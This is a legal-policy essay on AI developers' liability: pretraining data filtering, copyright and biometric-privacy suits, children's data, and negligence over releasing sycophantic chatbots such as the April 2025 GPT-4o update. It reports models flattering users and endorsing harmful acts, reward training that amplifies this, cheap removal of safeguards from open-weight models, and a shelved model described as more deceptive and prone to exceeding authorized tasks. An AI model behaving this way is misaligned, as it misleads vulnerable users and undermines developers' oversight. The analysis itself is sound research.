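In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on web text with and without material related to biological threats. One version of their filter used keywords to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to decide which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training. A stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a safe substitute for weapons knowledge, and no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts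 to restore the knowledge through further training (fine-tuning) for more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, found a smaller effect. Filtering reduced a model's accuracy on questions about weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Its general knowledge and coding ability did not decline significantly, although stricter filtering risked reducing its knowledge of chemistry and biology.

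Developers can filter more precisely by removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this method, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. The largest model trained on data filtered this way was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a thirtyfold cut in computing power.

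It is less clear how long the protection lasts once anyone can download the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of only about $80 for the largest model. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, made medical knowledge harder to restore by filtering it out and also actively suppressing it during training. Restoring it took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone, but a 20-fold increase would raise the cost of a $100 attack to only $2,000.

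The studies suggest that a basic filter is an affordable precaution with a real but limited benefit. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about $11,500 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Filtering a dataset 30 times as large would cost about $350,000 at the same rate, a tiny part of the cost of training a leading model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said large AI companies "could absolutely do this" but reveal little about whether they do, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has reported filtering hazardous biological knowledge out of the training data for the open-weight model it released in 2025.

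### Would a negligence claim succeed?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have found a developer at fault for failing to filter harmful content from its training data. Lawsuits over chatbots mostly challenge later decisions, and lawsuits over copyright and privacy in scraped data raise different issues.

Foreseeability should be the easiest part of the claim. LAION built filters for abuse images in 2021 because it expected to encounter them, and no image developer could plausibly call the problem unforeseeable after December 2023. Leading AI companies have warned that their models might help people make biological weapons. The precautions a careful developer would have taken depend on the date. PhotoDNA has existed since 2009, so it is hard to excuse a well-funded company that copied billions of images in 2022 without using any such tool. The main public evidence for filtering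 weapons knowledge out of large language models dates from August 2025, so a company that released a model before then has a better defense for not filtering it.

A developer might argue that it didn't need to filter because it added other safeguards later. This argument can't excuse keeping illegal images, because storing them is unlawful even if the model is trained not to display them. The argument is more persuasive for technical knowledge in a model that the company hosts, because the company can screen questions and answers and ban users. The plaintiff would then have to show that filtering would have prevented some harm that the other safeguards did not. Rathi and Radford note that people keep finding easy ways around such safeguards, which helps the plaintiff.

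Filtering training data matters more for an open-weight model, because users can remove the screening software and cheaply undo refusal training. The developer would point out that filtering can also be undone for $100. But not everyone who wants to misuse a model has the data and skill to retrain it, and a precaution can be worth taking even if it stops only some of them.

The developer's other main argument, which is sometimes true, is that filtering makes models worse. This counts as part of the burden in the cost-benefit test. Because an image model can combine concepts, some child-safety groups recommend removing all pictures of children from datasets that include adult sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested the effect of removing pictures of children, using images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abuse images. Users of the filtered models needed at most 12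 prompts to get an image of a child wearing glasses, and the models became worse at drawing playgrounds. Given these results, a plaintiff would have difficulty arguing that every careful developer must remove pictures of children.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a computer system overlaps with the knowledge needed to defend it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) also finds that, with enough computing power, a language model can do best when low-quality text is not filtered out, but this is little evidence about the effect of removing a small amount of weapons-related material. *Deep Ignorance* found no general loss in performance from removing 8% of documents, so a developer that argues filtering would make its model worse should have to show that it measured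 the loss.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible way to avoid the trade-off. During training, the model stores each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate module, which the company can delete from the public version and keep in a version for trusted users, such as a biosecurity laboratory. Anthropic has not used the method in any released model, so for now a plaintiff could not easily present it as a reasonable alternative design.

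Filtering also seems less effective at preventing harm from how a chatbot treats its users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviors. A family could not rely on the biology studies alone to show that removing some web pages would have stopped a chatbot from encouraging suicide.

### Tracing an output back to the data

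Causation is probably the hardest part of the claim. An image model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography can combine the two to produce abuse images, even if its training data contained none. Removing all 2,236 links to suspected abuse images from LAION-5B might therefore not have prevented any particular AI-generated abuse image.

Language models can also learn from very little data. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. If a filter missed a few passages, the model might have learned enough from them to give the same harmful answer. Researchers can estimate which training examples influenced an output, but they still don't understand well how training data relates to a model's abilities.

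The best evidence would come from retraining the model without the disputed material and comparing the two versions. *Deep Ignorance* and Anthropic's study both did this, but with models much smaller than the leading ones. Almost no plaintiff could afford to repeat a leading company's full training run, so an expert would have to compare smaller models and argue that the large one would behave similarly.

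An experiment showing that filtering reduces harmful answers might still not prove that the lack of filtering caused a particular victim's injury. If filtering would have prevented a third of harmful answers, any one victim would probably have been injured anyway. Each victim who sued separately could therefore lose, even though the company's failure to filter caused a third of the injuries. Each could win if filtering would have prevented 60% of harmful answers. Some states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival when a doctor was careless, but courts have rarely extended that rule beyond medicine.

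In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) argue that liability should push companies to know what data they used and how to retrain a system after a breach of the law. Better records would let a plaintiff find out whether a document was in the training data, though they would not prove that the document caused an answer.

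## Taking copyrighted works, faces and children's data

A person injured by a chatbot's answer may be unable to trace the answer back to the training data. Copyright owners and people whose data a company took without permission usually don't have to, because the law that protects them treats the taking itself as the wrong. Some of the statutes protecting them also base the amount the company owes on how blameworthy it was.

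### Copyright's scale of damages

Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes the copyright unless a defense applies, even if the copying was an honest mistake. An owner who registered the copyright in time can ask for statutory damages under 17 U.S.C. section 504(c) without proving a loss. These damages ordinarily range from $750 to $30,000 for each work. The minimum can fall to $200 if the infringer proves it had no reason to think it was infringing, and the maximum can rise to $150,000 if the owner proves the infringement was willful.

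Few developers could qualify for the $200 figure, because a defendant generally can't plead innocence if the published copy it used carried a copyright notice, as most books do. Courts generally call infringement willful if the company knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded that possibility. The Ninth Circuit has held that infringement isn't willful merely because the company should have known. A careless developer therefore faces the same range of damages as a careful one that misjudged the law. Willfulness raises only the maximum, so a jury can still award $750 for a work that a company infringed deliberately.

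### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from sites such as Library Genesis, and later bought print books in bulk and scanned them. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered whether each step was fair use, a defense that permits some unlicensed copying. The defense depends mainly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

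Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. He held that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, because building the library was a separate use that the lawful purpose of training did not excuse. He left damages, including whether Anthropic had acted willfully, for trial.

The parties settled before that trial for $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) counts 482,460 works, so the settlement is about $3,109 per work before legal fees and costs. The table compares that sum with the statutory amounts.

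| | Per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for an innocent infringer | $200 | $96 million |
| Ordinary minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for a willful infringer | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

The settlement is about four times the ordinary minimum but only 2% of the maximum for willful infringement. It does not establish any degree of fault, since a jury could have awarded $3,109 per work whether or not it found Anthropic willful. The last row helps explain why the company paid so much, because even a 2% chance of a $72.4 billion verdict is an expected loss of more than $1.4 billion. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small. Martínez-Olguín replied that they might have lost at trial, and that a verdict of many billions could have raised constitutional problems.

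According to the court's order, Anthropic represented that it had not trained any commercially released model on files from the two pirate libraries in the settlement. If so, Anthropic paid for how it acquired and stored the books. It could have avoided that liability by buying them first, usually for far less than $3,109 each. The Associated Press (2026) instead describes the settlement as payment for training Claude on pirated books.

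### *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta on fair use in a similar case brought by the novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other authors. Chhabria thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works, but these authors had not produced enough evidence of that harm.

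Meta had also used pirate libraries. Chhabria, unlike Alsup, judged the downloads together with the training they were for. He left open a claim that Meta's file-sharing software had passed pieces of the books to other people. Meta's defense is weaker on that claim, because giving pirated books to strangers does nothing to train a model. A July summary by the law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) lists a trial as scheduled on the remaining issues.

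The most important appellate ruling so far concerns an older kind of AI, a search engine built by Ross Intelligence that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, often using headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters editors write for its legal database, Westlaw. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that copyright protected the headnotes and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for much the same purpose. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

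Ross's system could only return existing text, and the court distinguished it from generative AI. Lawyers still expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in the generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision should worry a company that trains on a publisher's work to sell a substitute for it, but it matters less to a developer that trains a model on novels to write computer code.

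As of early December 2026, no appeals court appears to have decided whether training a generative model is fair use. The largest pending dispute is in New York, where publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works are awaiting a ruling in their case against OpenAI, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). Anthropic also claimed fair use in an April 2026 motion over song lyrics, and argued that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear in Claude's answers (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

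### When the law is unsettled

A company that trains on copyrighted books knows that it is copying them. To prove willfulness, the copyright owner must also show that the company knew the copying was unlawful or recklessly ignored that possibility. Disagreement among judges makes this harder to prove. Even the trial judge in *Ross* changed his position. He largely declined to decide the case without a trial in 2023, then revisited that decision in 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not* explains.

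Two Supreme Court decisions under other statutes suggest how courts might treat such a company. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Court held that an insurer had not been reckless because it had followed a reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *SuperValu* (2023), a case about fraud against the government, the Court looked instead at what the defendants believed when they acted. Under that approach, a developer whose managers privately thought the copying was illegal could not defend itself with a reasonable argument that it was legal if its lawyers found that argument only later. Courts should probably take the second approach in copyright cases, since willfulness concerns the infringer's state of mind.

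Uncertainty doesn't excuse the infringement itself. Congress exempted employees of nonprofit schools, libraries and archives from statutory damages if they reasonably believed their copying was fair use, but AI companies get no such exemption. If a court rejected OpenAI's defense and all 10.8 million works qualified, the ordinary minimum in statutory damages would be $8.1 billion. With that many works, their number can affect the total more than the degree of fault does.

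A sincere belief also becomes harder to defend as courts decide more cases. A company that started copying a rival's editorial notes in 2016 had a better argument than one that starts after the Third Circuit's decision.

### Faces and the Illinois statute

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 sets damages by fault more directly. A company must give written notice and get written consent before it collects a person's fingerprint or a scan of their face geometry. If the company violates the Act negligently, the person can recover $1,000 or their actual loss, whichever is greater. The $1,000 becomes $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation itself.

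The higher grade of fault led to a $228 million award against the railroad BNSF in 2022. Jurors found that it had recklessly or intentionally violated the act 45,600 times by collecting truck drivers' fingerprints. The judge then ordered a new trial on damages because the act makes them discretionary, and the parties settled for $75 million.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company commits a new violation every time it scans the same person. The restaurant chain White Castle, which had about 9,500 workers in the proposed class, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature changed the rule so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method. Under the new rule, those workers could recover at most $9.5 million for negligent collection and $47.5 million for reckless collection.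 The number of scans used to overwhelm the difference between the grades. Now a finding of recklessness multiplies the bill by five. (Judges initially disagreed about whether the change applied to suits already filed.)

Clearview AI is the best-known defendant to have built an AI system from people's faces. It copied billions of photos from social media and other websites, computed a numerical code for each face, and sold police a tool that identifies people from a picture. After *The New York Times* described the company in January 2020, several platforms demanded that it stop copying their users' photos, and people in Illinois and elsewhere sued.

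In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at the company's estimated value. If one million of Illinois's more than 12 million residents had valid claims, damages for negligence alone would have been $1 billion. The settlement amount therefore reflects what Clearview could pay more than how blameworthy it was. No jury decided whether the company had been negligent or reckless.

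The act would not necessarily cover an image generator trained on the same photos. Its definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, so the plaintiff would have to show that the developer had extracted face geometry from them. A claim can also fail if the relevant conduct did not take place primarily in Illinois, which is why Microsoft and Amazon defeated claims over a dataset of faces in 2022.

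European privacy law also takes fault into account, though it does not set fixed penalties. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that regulators can fine a company under the General Data Protection Regulation only for an intentional or negligent violation. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million.

### Children and "actual knowledge"

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a company to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. The rule applies to services directed to children, and to any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a particular child's data. A homework app for eight-year-olds must comply even if it never asks anyone's age. The act usually doesn't require a general chatbot to investigate its users' ages.

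A company gains actual knowledge if a user enters an age of 11, or if a parent reports that a child has an account. A statistic showing that many children lie about their ages would usually not be enough, because it does not identify any of them. The standard is therefore more lenient than negligence, and it gives companies a reason not to ask users their ages.

Chatbots make the standard harder to apply. Suppose a user who claimed to be 13 later writes that she is in fifth grade. The company's servers hold strong evidence that she is under 13, but perhaps no employee has read it. If the company's age-estimation software marks her account as a young child's, the company would have more trouble denying that it knew, especially if it used the estimate to choose what to show her.

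The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce COPPA, and parents cannot sue under it. Civil penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, but to obtain them the FTC must also show that the company knew its conduct broke the rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied that it knew. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle claims about YouTube. The FTC and New York alleged that YouTube knew some channels were aimed at children, and cited its boasts to toy companies about its popularity with children.

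Amazon's 2023 settlement involved AI training more directly. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely, partly to improve its speech recognition, and had kept some data even after parents had told the company to delete it. Amazon paid $25 million without admitting wrongdoing.

California treats deliberate ignorance more severely. Its consumer privacy law restricts the sale of data about people under 16, and a business that "willfully disregards" a consumer's age is treated as actually knowing that age. Under that rule, a company that stopped asking users their age because too many children answered truthfully could not use its ignorance as a defense.

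### The class action over ChatGPT

On October 13, 2026, a parent sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16, and a proposed nationwide class. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT draws out information about children's health and relationships, and that OpenAI builds profiles of them and trains its models on the data. A child can allegedly open an account just by entering a name, claiming to be at least 13 and clicking a button, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued the company separately the next day, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

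COPPA would be a poor basis for this suit because it does not let parents sue, does not cover the 16-year-old, and would probably require proof that OpenAI knew the younger child's age. The plaintiffs instead argue that ChatGPT's terms of use are void for minors under California law, so the children never validly agreed to give up their data. They want OpenAI to return what it gained, including by giving up a share of the company.

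A claim for the return of an unjust gain does not always require proof of fault, so the plaintiffs may not need to prove what OpenAI knew. But they would have to show that the company kept a benefit that belongs to the children, and one child's conversations probably add very little to a model. The Clearview settlement is a precedent for paying a class in shares, although the parties there agreed to it and Clearview had little cash. The complaint became public in October, and no court appears to have ruled on its allegations by early December.

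### Grading four collection practices

Website owners often opt out of data collection through a file called robots.txt, which lists pages they don't want automated crawlers to copy. If a developer's crawler read the file and copied those pages anyway, that proves the developer knew the owner objected, but not that it knew the copying was illegal. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that a fair use needs no permission, so a refusal of permission does not make the use unfair. In the United States, ignoring an opt-out is therefore weak evidence of willfulness on its own.

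The same conduct is more serious in the EU. A 2019 directive allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data analysis unless the owner has reserved the right in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A developer that detects a valid reservation and copies the work anyway knows of the fact that removes its permission under the directive.

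Using a known pirate library will often be reckless, and could be knowing, because the developer knows that the copies are unauthorized and could buy lawful copies of most books. The developer's best defense is that the law is still disputed. Chhabria did not treat the downloads as a separate wrong, and *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the OpenAI litigation, argues that unsavory sources are relevant only to the question of market effect. That defense would be persuasive if the company had sincerely relied on such a view at the time, but much less so if its employees had discussed how to hide the downloads.

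A general-audience service does not violate COPPA just by failing to check ages. That failure could still be negligent under ordinary tort law if the product poses a foreseeable danger to children and a reasonable check would have reduced the danger. If managers drop an age check because it keeps finding children, their conduct looks more like willful blindness.

A company's grade of fault rises most clearly when it keeps using material after receiving specific notice about it. A letter that identifies a pirated file, or a parent's message that identifies a child's account, tells the company exactly which material is in dispute. A general accusation that training is theft adds little to what every developer already knows. Cox avoided liability for its customers' infringement, but that ruling would not protect a company that copied or collected the material itself. If the company used the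 file or the child's data in its next training run, it would be making a new decision with knowledge of the complaint.

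## Releasing a model known to be sycophantic

Developers train their models partly on people's reactions. If users mark the answers they like, the developer can train the model to give more like them. But people often like to hear that they are right, so this training can produce sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when it should not. Unlike most defects, sycophancy can make a chatbot more popular, so a developer that relies on users' ratings may mistake it for an improvement.

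### How training on approval produces flattery

The developer first asks people to pick the better answer in each of a set of pairs. It uses their choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer by predicting how much people will like it. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to write higher-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behavior. This process is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

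Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when this process makes a model more sycophantic. In the most common kind of reward model, the gap between two scores depends on how often people prefer one answer to the other. If they prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealized version of the training that follows,

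new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × score),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how hard the developer pushes the model toward high scores.

Suppose the original model endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Gentle training (β = 1) raises the share of agreeable answers to 27%. Heavy training (β = 5) raises it to 65%, even though raters preferred agreement only 60% of the time. The effect is small if the original model almost never makes the mistake. If it does so in one answer in a thousand, heavy training still leaves the share below 1%. Sycophancy should therefore be worst on questions where the original model has no firm answer, such as whether a user was right to stop speaking to a relative.

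A developer cannot rule out sycophancy by checking that honest answers score higher on average, because under heavy training a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can outweigh that average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often gave agreement higher scores, and that the chatbot's behavior shifted in every setup they tried. They also derived a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. To apply it, a developer needs a way to detect when a user is mistaken, which is much easier for arithmetic than for a quarrel with a spouse.

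Developers knew about sycophancy well before 2025. In October 2023, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. After that, a company that trained a chatbot on users' approval could hardly claim that flattery was unforeseeable.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers measure sycophancy about facts by writing prompts in which the user states a false belief and counting how often the model agrees with it. They can also ask the same questions without the user's opinion, to separate sycophantic errors from those the model would make anyway.

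Personal advice rarely has one correct answer, so *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with people's judgments. Across about 3,000 requests for advice, the 11 models tested endorsed what users had done 47% more than human advisers did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, including deception and self-harm. When the models took a clear position on these, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

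Reddit voters and advice columnists may be harsher than most people's friends, so these figures depend on the choice of human advisers, but they are still useful for comparing models. Because a language model graded the answers, a developer could cheaply repeat such a test before every release. A family suing for negligence could cite that test as the precaution the developer failed to take.

### What flattery does to users

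Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, 804 participants imagined being in a dispute in which most people had judged them to be wrong, then read either a flattering answer or a critical one. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

In the second experiment, people who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right, a difference of about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences in the imagined disputes were larger, at 62% and 28%. Adjusting for personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI barely changed the results, so the effect does not seem limited to unusually vulnerable people.

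Participants nevertheless rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that tests a new model by asking users whether they like it may therefore get a better result because the model is misleading them.

These experiments are good evidence that flattery distorts people's judgment. But they measured what people said they would do after a short conversation about a fairly minor dispute, so they don't show that flattery causes delusions or suicide. Research on warmth is somewhat closer to those cases. In a 2025 study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and found that the models made more errors and endorsed more false beliefs, particularly when users wrote that they were sad. A family suing over a death would still need transcripts and medical evidence about the person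 who died.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The company's May 2 account of its mistakes, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is self-interested but unusually detailed, and several of its admissions would help a plaintiff.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI now believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

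Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, but by OpenAI's account none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although it had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while", and its own Model Spec, the public rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it.

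OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold the update back because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

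The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on the post (2025), thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the expert testers. The user trial deserved especially little weight, because flattery tends to raise users' ratings. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so delaying it a week for testing would probably have done little harm. A jury could easily find that a reasonable company would have waited. If few competitors tested for sycophancy at the time, OpenAI could cite industry custom, but that defense may fail for the reason Learned Hand gave in his tugboat decision.

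Later reporting suggests the testers' warning was more specific. In November 2025, the *New York Times* reported that members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the new version too eager to validate users, and that employees had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. It also reported that users in the trial were more likely to return to the new version each day. If that is right, some employees recognized the defect before launch, and managers had commercial reasons to overlook it. The reporting relied partly on unnamed employees, so a court would want to see the internal messages.

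OpenAI's public apology could be used as evidence. Courts often exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident, but that rule does not generally cover statements about what employees knew beforehand. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims. If ChatGPT is a product, the families suing in California might be able to show jurors the sycophancy tests that OpenAI added later.

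### Knowing about flattery and knowing about danger

A manager who knows that a model overpraises users' poems may not realize that the model could endanger anyone. In a case about a death, recklessness depends on what the company knew about the danger, not just what it knew about the flattery.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on April 27, 2025 that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". This is strong evidence that an officer of the company knew about the flattery, and it suggests that the problem began before the April update. But Altman could have found the chatbot annoying without recognizing that it was dangerous.

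Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. After that, the company could not credibly deny knowing of a general danger.

The evidence about what OpenAI understood before the launch is more mixed. The company already tested how its models answered questions about suicide, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published research linking heavy use of ChatGPT with loneliness and dependence, though it did not establish causation. But OpenAI wrote in May that people had only recently begun using ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus. That explanation is a partial defense to recklessness but a weak one to negligence, because a reasonable company would try to find out how people use its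 product.

By October 2025 OpenAI had much more specific information. It estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million it then reported, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Its newest model behaved as intended 91% of the time in its tests of difficult conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for an earlier version.

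These figures give much better notice than the general tendency to err that did not establish fault in *Walters*. They show that many people in danger used the product and that it sometimes handled hard cases badly. They do not show how many people it harmed or identify anyone whose death was practically certain, so they support a claim of recklessness better than a claim of intent.

### The letter from 42 attorneys general

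On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general from across the country wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). They linked chatbots to several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California and a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and also cited poisonings, domestic violence and hospitalizations for psychosis (Attorneys General, 2025).

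The signatories cited OpenAI's own May 2025 post as evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make a model fuel anger or urge impulsive actions. They asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by January 16, 2026. The changes included testing for sycophancy before release, keeping a warning permanently visible beside the box where users type, recalling a product if the company could not stop dangerous outputs, and separating decisions about safety from decisions about revenue.

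Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* notes that such letters have no legal force but create a record that the companies were warned. The letter it describes is stronger evidence than the one that 44 attorneys general sent in August 2025 about sexualized conversations with children, because it names the defect, traces it to a training method and lists deaths. At least three of the people who died had used ChatGPT, so the letter gave OpenAI especially direct notice. For a company whose chatbot was not linked to any of the incidents, the letter mainly shows that the company should have tested its own product. The letter relied partly on press reports and unproven claims in lawsuits, so it does not prove that flattery caused the deaths.

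The attorneys general also asked each company to name executives responsible for sycophancy and for product releases. Naming them would make it easier to connect malice to a policymaker, which California requires for punitive damages. It would probably also make someone at the company more careful.

### The same choice at five dates

The table grades a decision to release a sycophantic model, or keep one in use, at five dates. The first three rows cover what OpenAI did, based on public evidence. The last two cover a hypothetical company that releases a model that failed the company's own sycophancy test, without fixing it or effectively warning users. No public evidence shows that OpenAI has done this since the letter.

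| Date | What the company knew | Available precaution | Strongest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2025 update | Training on approval can produce flattery | Add a sycophancy test to the release process | Negligence |
| At launch, April 24–25, 2025 | Some expert testers distrusted the model | Delay the update and investigate | Negligence |
| After the rollback | Flattery can endanger mental health | Test every version, warn users and withdraw the worst versions | Negligence at first, with recklessness arguable by August |
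| After the December 2025 letter | Officials had linked flattering chatbots to deaths | Withdraw a model that fails the test | Recklessness |
| October 2026 | Experiments, lawsuits and internal data all pointed to the danger | Hold back the launch, as OpenAI had just done with another model | Recklessness, and possibly malice in California |

On OpenAI's own account, managers trusted a bad measurement, which is a typical case of negligence. OpenAI also worked over the weekend to roll the update back quickly, which counts against recklessness because a company indifferent to a danger does not usually hurry to remove it. But a jury could find recklessness if internal messages showed that a manager understood the update might push unstable users toward self-harm and released it to increase daily use.

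On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported that it gave sycophantic answers less than 6% of the time in tests designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but many users missed it, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. The restored version was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April, but the company had measured it as more sycophantic than GPT-5. OpenAI was offering it more than three months after acknowledging that sycophancy could endanger people.

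OpenAI can argue that adults should be able to choose the chatbot they prefer, and that taking away one they had come to depend on might hurt them. Courts weigh a product's benefits as well as its dangers, so this is a serious defense. But a user's preference for flattery is a weak reason to provide it to someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI could have restored the model with a prominent warning, or stopped using it for conversations that showed signs of a crisis. Whether leaving out such measures was reckless would depend on what OpenAI knew by then about the older model's effect on people in crisis.

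In the last two rows, the letter alone would not make the company reckless rather than careless. The company's own test result would matter more, because it would show that this particular model had the defect. California's malice standard is harder to meet, because the danger must have been probable. None of the rows meets the strict definition of knowledge, because a company that releases a model to everyone rarely has a particular victim in mind.

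### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks, but it did not report more flattery.

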